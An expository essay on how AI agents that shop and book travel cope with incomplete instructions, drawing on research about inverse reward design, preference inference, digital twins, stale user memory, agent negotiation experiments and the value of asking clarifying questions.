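An incomplete instruction is harmless if the options differ only in what it mentions, as with energy tariffs for the same electricity. It is also harmless if the agent can hold everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in that case, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for the person. An agent could read "cheapest" as "cheapest among flights no worse than my usual ones in other ways", which would rule out B and C. But flights differ in dozens of ways, and a strict version of this rule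 might leave no flight to buy.

Another solution is to let the person revise the objective as the machine works. This succeeds in the model if the machine moves in small steps and never gives up any of an omitted attribute without gaining something it was asked for. The person must also keep the objective focused on whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes. In the flight case, the agent shows the traveller option B, the traveller objects to the layover, and the agent searches again with both criteria. But buying a nonrefundable ticket is one large step, so the traveller has to revise the objective before the agent buys it.

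If the machine may also waste resources, that reassurance no longer holds in the model. The best outcome the person can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching the machine off immediately.

### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Contracts between people have the same gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list reasons why nobody writes a complete contract. People can't foresee every situation, and drafting more terms takes effort. Some terms are too hard to describe or verify, and sometimes the parties would rather wait to settle terms until they know more. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

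Incomplete contracts still work because people take into account more than the written terms. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The worker understands that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

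Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that, as a substitute for this, an AI agent needs to be able to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. A fixed list of norms wouldn't work, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, hardly anyone will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients.

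They also cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when only some of the tasks in a job are easy to measure, it can be better to reward those tasks less. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. The fare is the easiest part of a trip to measure, so an agent might serve the traveller better by giving it less weight. For example, an agent that ignored savings of less than $50 would not have moved from B to C, though it would still have preferred B to A.

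An agent can use norms to rule out extreme choices. But norms concern what people in general may expect, so the agent can't infer from them whether a particular traveller would wait seven hours to save $100.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the person who wrote it wants. That person chose the words with certain situations in mind, so the words are a good guide in those situations but perhaps not in others.

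The machine starts with a set of goals the author might have. For each one, it works out how likely the author would have been to give the instruction:

P(instruction | goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well a machine that followed the instruction would serve that goal in the situations the author foresaw, and β measures how good the author is at writing instructions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' formula then gives the probability of each goal, given the instruction. The machine then picks a plan that does well even on the plausible goal it serves worst.

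Suppose the traveller wrote "always book the cheapest" while thinking of domestic trips on which every flight was nonstop. The instruction would have worked equally well on those trips whether or not the traveller minded layovers, so the agent cannot infer from it how much the traveller would pay to avoid an hour of layover. The table shows the full cost of each flight if that amount is $0, $15 or $30.

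| Flight | $0 an hour | $15 an hour | $30 an hour | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,450 | $1,495 | $1,540 | $1,540 |
| B | $1,390 | $1,780 | $2,170 | $2,170 |
| C | $1,380 | $1,980 | $2,580 | $2,580 |

A has the lowest worst-case cost, so the cautious agent buys it. On a domestic trip with only nonstop flights, the same agent would buy the cheapest. It acts cautiously only when conditions differ from those the author had in mind, so the method partly protects against distribution shift as well as omissions.

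Caution can raise the average cost. If the agent were 95% sure that the traveller didn't mind layovers at all, and gave a 5% chance that they would pay $30 to avoid each hour of layover, B would have the lowest average cost. The cautious agent would still buy A, which costs about $25 more on average. That may be a reasonable premium for avoiding a ruined trip, but a user who books every week might not want to pay it each time.

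The agent's choice can also depend on what it compares each option with. Suppose it compares every flight with C. If the traveller doesn't mind layovers, A is $70 worse than C and B is $10 worse, so C looks like the safe choice and the agent buys it, despite the 40-hour layover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and tested several baselines. The best was the typical result in the situations that the person writing the instruction had foreseen. Here that would be an ordinary nonstop flight, and the agent would again choose A.

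In the main experiment, a designer rewarded a simulated robot for reaching a target and keeping off the grass, but forgot that there might be lava. The cautious robot avoided lava reliably when its sensors identified each type of ground. It did worse when it had to rely on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would avoid even an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs its candidate goals to include one close to the true goal. An agent that considers how much a customer might mind layovers but never considers refund terms will confidently buy a nonrefundable ticket.

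### Learning from how the user has left things

An agent may also learn what a user wants from the state of their home, calendar or accounts. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, someone has probably been walking around it.

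Their method assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time before the robot arrives. It calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in its present state under different possible preferences, and selects the preferences that make that state most likely. The robot then adds these preferences to its instruction, with a weight its designers choose. In a small simulated room, a robot instructed only to reach a door went around the vase.

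The method can also identify changes Alice would welcome. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, and one of two batteries was already gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the second battery. Robots that avoided all side effects let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention the train. This is a weakness of holding everything constant, since users sometimes want an agent to use things up.

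But the robot broke a vase that stood far from Alice's route. She had never needed to avoid the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. A calendar without long layovers is equally weak evidence that a traveller dislikes them if no past trip offered one.

How long the robot assumes Alice has been acting also matters. Two apples in her basket suggest that she likes collecting apples if she has just started, but not if she has had all day. Similarly, an agent trying to cut a household's bills might notice that the user has kept an expensive phone plan through nine renewals. That is good evidence that they like the plan if they compared it with others each year, but almost no evidence if they forgot about it.

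Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should carry out tasks it has inferred this way, because it might do them instead of what Alice asked for. An agent that sees a full wine rack should probably not order more wine. The 2021 paper *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* extends the method beyond simple grid worlds.

### Small errors about many attributes

Both remedies leave the agent with an imperfect picture of the user. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, examines how much a very large search is worth when that picture is slightly wrong. In this model, mentioned earlier, people do better by meeting two candidates in person than by sending AI clones to search among any number.

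Each person in the model is a point with k coordinates, one for each attribute. The searcher is at the centre of a ball with radius 1, everyone else is scattered evenly through it, and the searcher wants the closest match. Each person's clone is a copy of their point with random error in every coordinate. The platform picks the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone. Liang notes that the model also applies when a family describes its ideal home to an AI system, which then judges the homes on offer.

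With a single attribute, the best of m people met in person is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1). If the typical clone error is 0.05, it takes 17 in-person meetings to beat a platform with unlimited candidates. The platform's advantage is limited because two people may not match perfectly even if their clones do.

With many attributes, the ceiling drops. A randomly chosen person is at an average distance of k/(k + 1), and the better of two is closer by

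k / [(2k + 1)(k + 1)].

Liang proves that as k grows, the platform's advantage over a random match eventually shrinks faster than this, so two meetings are enough. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates and an error variance of 0.05, two meetings became enough at about 150 attributes.

The result is less damaging to shopping agents than it first appears. With 150 attributes, a random match is 0.993 away on average and the better of two is 0.990 away, so meeting two people in person barely helps either. The simulation's errors are also large compared with the differences between people. Because the ball's radius stays at 1, each attribute has a variance across people of 1/(k + 2) when there are k attributes, or about 0.007 for 150. The combined error of two clones has a variance of 0.1, about 15 times as large. With only the six attributes that matter for a flight, the true variance is 0.125,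 which exceeds the error variance, and the platform does better in the simulation.

The model suggests that developers should focus more on reducing the agent's errors than on widening its search. Comparing more candidates can improve the match only up to a limit, but as the errors shrink to zero, a large enough search finds a nearly perfect match. An agent that accounts for layovers and compares 20 flights will usually do better than one that sorts 2,000 by fare.

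Liang also finds that the platform favours people whose clones are more accurate, even when those people are no better as matches. If the same holds for products, agents will tend to choose products with detailed listings over equally good products with sparse ones.

### How far common sense reaches

Much of this theory describes machines that have no information beyond their objective. Current language models have already learned that most people dislike long layovers, so a good one can interpret "cheapest" as "cheapest reasonable flight". Pretraining therefore supplies much of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought agents would need to build, and would probably keep many of today's agents from buying B or C.

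Tests from 2026 suggest that this common sense is useful but inconsistent. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models simple requests on a simulated iPhone, each with unstated requirements that the agent could discover. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earbuds. The agent also has to switch the sound to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio setting changes.

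The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios, and on average it met 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario. These figures are weak evidence of how agents handle everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. The agents also couldn't ask questions, and newer models may well do better. Models often failed because they acted without checking the calendar or the current settings, and so missed available facts that general knowledge about people couldn't supply.

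GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, but its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%. Users whose agent switches to a newer model therefore can't be sure it will be better at noticing what their instructions left out.

*EComAgentBench* (2026) tests shopping agents on tasks whose requirements are spread across the request, a profile of the user and the user's answers to questions. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, but only 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about.

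General knowledge is least useful when users differ from each other or haven't yet made up their minds. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. Apart from gender, no feature was equally easy or hard for everyone, so an agent couldn't have predicted what each person would be able to tell it.

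Saracay and colleagues tested agents with simulated shoppers who form preferences only when an agent helps them in the right way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it started with the full list of preferences. When the shopper started with only a few and had five turns of conversation, the pair ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. Real shoppers would often be happy with a similar item, so the test is stricter than real shopping. But the model could clearly search well enough, and the drop came from what it and the shopper didn't know about what the shopper wanted.

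In the flight example, an agent with good common sense can easily choose between A and B, because B is better only for someone who would pay less than $2.61 to avoid an hour of layover. The choice is harder if there is also a flight D, which costs $1,330 and has an 8-hour layover. D is $120 cheaper than A but takes five hours longer, so the break-even value is $24 an hour. An agent that assumes the typical traveller would pay $30 to avoid an hour of layover will buy A.

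That mistake costs a traveller whose figure is $20 only $20. A student who would happily read in the airport and values the time at $5 an hour loses $95.

Some users' preferences differ in kind from the average user's. For example, one traveller would enjoy a day with a sister in Los Angeles. If B's layover is there, the literal agent chooses correctly between A and B, while the agent with common sense does not.

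## Whether instructions or past choices tell an agent more

An agent could learn about the sister in Los Angeles from the instruction, if the traveller mentions her, or from earlier trips, if they include a few nights there. Ellis and Huang tested whether instructions or past choices are more informative, using choices between lotteries instead of flights.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

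The researchers recruited adults in the United States between February and April 2026. They analysed 267 of the 296 who finished, leaving out people whose prompts were uninformative or contained pasted text. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote a prompt describing how they like to choose. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's first 13 choices, another received the prompt, and each predicted the new choices. People had good reason to write a useful prompt because the agent's picks could determine their bonus.

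| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Guessing at random would score 50%, so most of the agents' success came from general knowledge of how people choose. The person's prompt added about 0.8 correct predictions out of 13, and their past choices added about 1.2. A standard economic formula fitted to the same choices scored 75%, which suggests that Claude was already using most of the useful information in them.

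The agent with the past choices and the agent with the prompt disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. One of them had to be right each time, and the gap in their overall scores implies that the agent with the choices was right in about 57% of these cases. But when Ellis and Huang gave Claude both kinds of information, it followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Claude therefore favoured the slightly less accurate source. That could still be sensible for a shopping agent, since an instruction may contain a change of mind that a record of past choices could not show.

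Two past choices from the harder questions raised the score as much as a prompt did, but two from the easy questions raised it only from 65% to 68%. In an easy question, one lottery was better in every respect or paid far more on average, so nearly everyone chose it. Such choices reveal little about a person's preferences, as with the 50 flight choices in which the cheapest flight was also nonstop.

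The information in the choices could also be put into words, but people found this hard. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude wrote more about expected value. GPT-5.4 wrote weaker prompts, which led to a score of 71%, but it scored 74% when it worked from Claude's. A shopping agent could perhaps draft a description of the user's tastes from their past choices and let the user correct it.

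### People who depart from expected utility theory

The choices had a larger advantage for people who depart from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. According to this theory, a person attaches a utility u to each prize, multiplies it by the prize's probability, and picks the lottery with the higher total. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, then

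u($30) > 0.8 × u($40).

Now cut both chances to a quarter of what they were, leaving a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40),

so the person should still go for the $30. Many people switch to the $40 instead. Economists associate such reversals with Maurice Allais, who wrote about them in 1953.

In the first set of lotteries, each person could make up to four reversals of this general type. A quarter of people made none, and 23% made three or four. For people with no reversals, the estimates imply that the agent with the prompt predicted 77% of new choices and the agent with the past choices 78%. For people with four reversals, the figures are about 61% and 68%.

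Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make reversals have more to explain. Someone who follows the theory needs to convey only how they feel about risk, while someone who makes reversals must also describe how their attitude changes when a prize is certain. Their choices reflect this change without any explanation. Carelessness could also produce reversals, but it is a poor explanation for why the gap between the two agents grew. It would make people harder to predict by either method, which would push both agents' accuracy towards 50% and shrink the gap.

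The results have other limits. The overall difference is only three points, and it was measured on choices between lotteries. The new problems also closely resembled the old ones. Two were earlier problems with the stakes multiplied by ten, and most of the others were slight variations. The agent saw both lotteries in every pair, whereas a shop's record often leaves out what the user looked at and rejected. Above all, between the two sets of choices these people had no hurt back, funeral or other event that a prompt could have reported, so the experiment left out much of what makes instructions valuable to a consumer agent.

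### The same goal in different people's words

People also differ in how well they can instruct an agent, even when they know exactly what they want. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal at any price in between divided a gain of $4,000. Participants earned more when their agents captured more of that gain, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

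The identity of the person behind the agent accounted for 73% of the variation in outcomes, according to Grigory Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas under the same title. If deals varied with a standard deviation of $1,000, for example, differences between people alone would produce a standard deviation of about $850, and everything else, including randomness in the model, would produce about $520. Differences in taste should not have affected the results, because everyone had the same goal.

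Differences in the text of the prompts explained 63% of the variation, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained 17%. These shares overlap, since a person's traits influence what they write. A gender gap appeared even though the agents received no information about gender, and it was the reverse of the gap in negotiations between people. Switching to better models made little difference.

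Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the skill of instructing an agent to pursue one's goal. In Bronevetsky's summary, bad prompts set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good prompts explain a strategy and the overall aim. Bronevetsky also suggests that the differences may shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate. Until then, two users with identical wishes may pay different prices for the same car because one writes better instructions.

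### Digital twins on new kinds of question

A record might avoid this problem, because the user doesn't have to describe anything. Researchers have tested how useful a very detailed record can be by building "digital twins", language models that receive extensive information about one person and answer questions as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which each person spent about 145 minutes answering over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning, economic preferences and prices. In an earlier test on held-out questions, digital twins simulating these people reached 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

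Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as luxury goods, privacy and hiring algorithms, and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, an answer one point off scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins predict which people give higher answers than others.

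| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Using the 500 answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over using no information, and hardly at all over using facts such as age, income and region. The gain in correlation was larger, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak. If answers follow a bell curve, twins' predictions with that correlation would correctly identify which of two random people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation they found was 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1.

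One reason for the weak results is that the twins stayed too close to what the model would have answered anyway. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model with no personal information than to that of the person it was supposed to represent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test with personality questionnaires, also found that models often stayed near the population average. According to the paper, a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has captured an individual. A shopping agent with this tendency would give similar recommendations to users with very different records. People near the average might never notice, and in Peng and colleagues' data the twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education.

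Results look better when the questions resemble the data. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. The best of their 60 set-ups reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. Choosing the best of 60 somewhat overstates performance, and the two projects may not have measured exactly the same thing, but the gap in correlation is large.

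The lottery experiment fits this pattern, since just 13 choices were useful for predicting very similar ones. How closely a record relates to the decision seems to matter more than its length. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) similarly argues about Twin-2K-500 that broader coverage does not by itself produce a faithful twin, and it proposes a method that selects the relevant past answers for each new task. A year of grocery orders is probably a decent guide to next week's groceries, but it may tell an agent choosing a first pushchair little more than that the user lives in a small flat and dislikes spending money.

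### How a record goes stale

Even a relevant record becomes less reliable with age. If a preference has a 2% chance of changing each month, a note about it has a 78% chance of still being right after a year (0.98¹²) and a 48% chance after three years. An adult's shoe size stays the same for much longer than this and a baby's nappy size soon changes, so an agent needs some idea of how long each kind of fact lasts.

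Users may mention a change without saying which of the assistant's notes it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work, then months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. They never say that they have stopped cycling, but the injury is a clue in the record to this concept shift, and a sensible assistant would not suggest a bike commute that week.

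The *STALE* benchmark has 400 such scenarios, set within long chat histories. In half of them, a new fact replaces an old one of the same kind. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has a knock-on effect, as with the leg and the bike. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, with direct replacements before the slash and knock-on effects after it.

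| Test | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the old fact is outdated when asked about it | 35 / 9 | 92 / 69 | 91 / 89 |
| Rejects a question that assumes the old fact | 2 / 2 | 30 / 14 | 78 / 75 |
| Uses the new fact in an open request | 29 / 17 | 71 / 55 | 32 / 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a change when asked directly. It did much worse when the user's question contained the outdated assumption, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". Shoppers might well ask such questions out of habit.

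CUPMem, a prototype memory system by Chao and colleagues, checks which old notes to retire whenever new information arrives. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it still failed most open-ended requests, such as planning the week's commute, which are probably the closest to what people ask of a consumer agent.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, explain part of this difficulty. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a draft of weekend ideas may be full of places in Seattle without stating that the user lives there, so a program that checks each statement in the draft against the record finds nothing false. Sun and He's method lists what has changed about the user and checks the draft against each change. It raised the *STALE* score modestly, from 68.6% for their previous system to 73.6%.

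*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated users with six months of conversation each. A user might mention becoming a chief executive without saying how this had changed the way they wanted advice given. The models then chose between five replies. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Most errors had little to do with outdated preferences. On average, the models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and they picked the outdated reply in 29% of their errors, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Li and colleagues had removed any question that one of five models could answer without the history, which makes all the scores low. The conversations were mostly about emotional support,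 storytelling and romance, so the scores may not apply to shopping.

A more informative test covered 200 changed preferences and included newer models. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the relevant conversations, they scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A keyword search of the history found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have, because someone describing a new job, for example, uses different words when they later ask for advice.

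An agent shouldn't discard its notes whenever something happens to the user, because most of them would still be right after a typical event. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of those events were followed by large changes in several related preferences, and some of those changes may have come from inconsistency in how people fill in ratings.

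When an agent buys things, its own purchases also enter the record of the user's past choices. If it reorders the same shampoo every six weeks, the record will eventually show ten purchases that look like loyalty, although the user may have chosen the shampoo only once. An agent that treats all ten as the user's choices will become more confident that the user prefers that shampoo, without any new evidence, so it should record who made each choice.

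### Whether users notice poor representation

Users could correct some of these problems if they knew how well their agents represented them. In the lottery experiment, people had to decide whether the agent given their past choices or the one given their prompt would choose for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which was not significantly better than chance.

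People were trying to choose well, since 82% picked an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other. But they greatly overestimated the difference between the two, and those who trusted their own prompt were on average wrong about which was better. The choice was also very hard because the agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions. Luck partly determined which one scored higher, so even someone who understood both perfectly would sometimes have picked the one that scored lower.

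Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved larger differences and real goods. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees in San Francisco $100 each to spend in a week-long market for used belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents did everything else without consulting their users. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

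Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are considerable because the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study with a similar result, in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14% in profit compared with negotiations between equals.

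People whose agent ran on Haiku didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the four versions by what they had bought and sold in each, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Some of them may have noticed, because with so few people a standard test would detect a difference only if at least 20 preferred Opus. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes both models, so they may have been more inclined than most people to be pleased with an agent.

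Anthropic showed participants in *Project Deal* the results of all four markets before they filled in the survey. Ordinary users will know less, because someone who sells a bike through an agent normally sees only one price. If the agent gets $38, the user may be happy with the sale and never learn that another agent would have got $65.

*Project Deal* and *Agentic Interactions* appear to reach different conclusions about what affects an agent's results. In *Project Deal*, users who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, whereas Imas and colleagues found in *Agentic Interactions* that prompts mattered a lot and the choice of model very little. Differences in set-up may explain much of this. Participants in the *Agentic Interactions* car negotiation wrote their own strategies, so their writing skill directly affected the results.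 In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed people to get the information it needed, which may have made writing skill matter less. Anthropic also compared only aggressive instructions with all others, a much cruder measure than the full text of a prompt.

### The second snowboard

One participant in *Project Deal* found at the exchange that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic remarks that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard twice, but also that the agent had modeled his preferences uncannily well.

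Both remarks are right, because a taste is different from a current need. The chance that a user wants a purchase is roughly

P(wants it) = P(likes it) × P(needs one now, if they like it).

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user likes this snowboard, but the user already has a snowboard and has only a 2% chance of needing another. Buying it would then be right about 2% of the time. If a stranger has a 5% chance of liking the snowboard and, if so, a 30% chance of needing one, buying it for them would be right 1.5% of the time. So even though the agent knows the user's taste almost perfectly, its purchase is barely more likely to be right than one made for a stranger.

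Tests like the lottery experiment can't reveal this mistake, because choosing one lottery doesn't make a person want a similar one any less. Past choices in such tests are evidence only of taste. Buying a product can show both that a person likes it and that they no longer need one. The need for coffee returns within weeks, and an agent can estimate when from the gaps between orders. A snowboard may not need replacing for ten years, unless it breaks sooner.

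To avoid the second snowboard, the agent needed to know what the user already owned, either from a record of his possessions or from a few words in the interview. Better knowledge of his tastes wouldn't have helped. Even a perfect list of what he owned wouldn't show whether he wanted a spare for his brother.

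## When an agent should ask, and how well agents do it

Asking "Do you want a spare?" would have settled whether the user wanted a second snowboard. But an agent saves the user little effort if they have to confirm every detail, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

The standard measure is the value of information, which is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the agent learns a fact before it acts. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea in a 1961 book on decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents that run on language models. For a question q, they calculate

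VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(y) − V(now).

V(now) is the expected value of the best choice the agent can make with what it already knows. V(y) is the expected value of its best choice after the user gives answer y, and P(y) is the probability of that answer. The agent adds up the results for all possible answers (Σ), then subtracts a penalty for interrupting the user. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

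Flight B from Melbourne to Washington is $60 cheaper than flight A but adds 23 hours of layover. Suppose the traveller either would pay $30 to avoid each hour of layover or doesn't mind layovers at all. Choosing B would leave the traveller $630 worse off if they mind layovers, while choosing A would cost them $60 if they don't.

If the agent thinks it 70% likely that the traveller minds, A's expected loss is 0.3 × $60 = $18 and B's is 0.7 × $630 = $441, so the agent should pick A if it can't ask. A perfect answer would remove the $18 expected loss. If the traveller values avoiding an interruption at $5, the agent should therefore ask. At 95%, the answer is worth only 0.05 × $60 = $3, which is less than $5, so the agent should buy A without asking.

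| Probability that the traveller minds | Best choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | $3 |
| 70% | A | $18 |
| 50% | A | $30 |
| 8.7% | A or B | $55 |
| 5% | B | $31.50 |
| 0.5% | B | $3.15 |

The traveller's answer is most valuable at a probability of 8.7%, where the two flights have the same expected loss. The agent is most uncertain about the traveller at 50%, but the answer is less valuable there because flight A is clearly the safer purchase.

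Many agents follow a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a set level. In this example, an agent that is 95% sure the traveller minds has little reason to ask, while one that is 95% sure the traveller doesn't mind should ask, because asking is worth $31.50. No single confidence level gives the right behaviour in both cases.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with such rules on four tasks. In one, the agent saw which flights a person had chosen in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new ones they would prefer. In another, the researchers removed details from shopping requests, so a request for a red Adidas T-shirt in medium became a request for a T-shirt. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. However, the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question and the size of the rewards, which a real agent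 would have to estimate for each user.

The formula also treats each task separately. If the traveller takes four similar trips a year, an answer worth $3 on one trip is worth about $12 over the year, which justifies asking a question that costs $5. This holds only if the agent saves the answer and the preference lasts the year.

### When the agent is sure and wrong

These calculations depend on the agent's probability estimates. Dong and colleagues obtain them by prompting the language model to estimate how likely each possibility is. A model can be badly overconfident when conditions differ from those in its training data.

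Suppose an agent has learned from domestic trips with layovers of an hour or two, which hardly anyone minded. It estimates a 0.5% chance that the Melbourne traveller minds, calculates that an answer is worth $3.15, and buys B without asking. If 70% of travellers on this route do mind, not asking costs them $441 on average. The agent uses its mistaken probability to decide whether to ask, so it fails to ask when a question would help most.

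The opposite error does much less harm here. If the agent is wrongly certain that the traveller minds, it will buy A, which costs the traveller at most $60.

A developer could limit the damage by having the agent assign expensive possibilities a probability of at least, say, 5% on unfamiliar kinds of trips. At 5%, the answer is worth $31.50, which is more than the $5 cost of asking, so the agent asks. This rule would add some needless questions, but preventing one $630 mistake would cover the cost of 126 of them.

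Such a rule can't help when the agent doesn't notice that it has something to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, along with a log of 3,051 past events in a fictional user's life. The log contained some of the missing details, but only the user knew the others. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log showed which restaurant the user meant but not the time or the number of guests. One agent booked a round trip with the app's pre-filled dates because it never treated the dates as a choice.

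Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 26% of the details that only the user knew. When it had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting, it asked about 85% and completed 54% of tasks correctly, up from 39%. But 43% of its questions uncovered something it needed, down from 60%.

The extra step is worthwhile only for some tasks. It added 1.13 interruptions per task and raised the success rate by 14.6 percentage points, or nearly eight interruptions for each additional task done correctly. At $5 per interruption, each additional success costs about $39, which is worth paying to avoid a ruined trip but not to avoid getting the wrong brand of coffee.

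### Questions a user cannot answer yet

Even a question about something important is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Saracay and colleagues built this problem into CoPref, a model of how shoppers form preferences. It borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

- **Search features** are ones the shopper can state when asked, such as size or budget.
- **Experience features** are ones the shopper can judge only after seeing examples, such as a style of neckline.
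- **Credence features** are ones that need an explanation first, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric.

Their sweater study supports the model, since different people needed help with different features. When participants asked for examples, they went on to state a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% when they asked for an explanation. 44% of participants asked for both kinds of help. This was a lenient test, since any written preference counted as a success and nobody had to buy the sweater. Still, both kinds of help seem to let people answer questions they had been stuck on.

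Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated shoppers who follow the CoPref model. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's history of buying clothes or rating films or books. The agent has five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue, and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the target.

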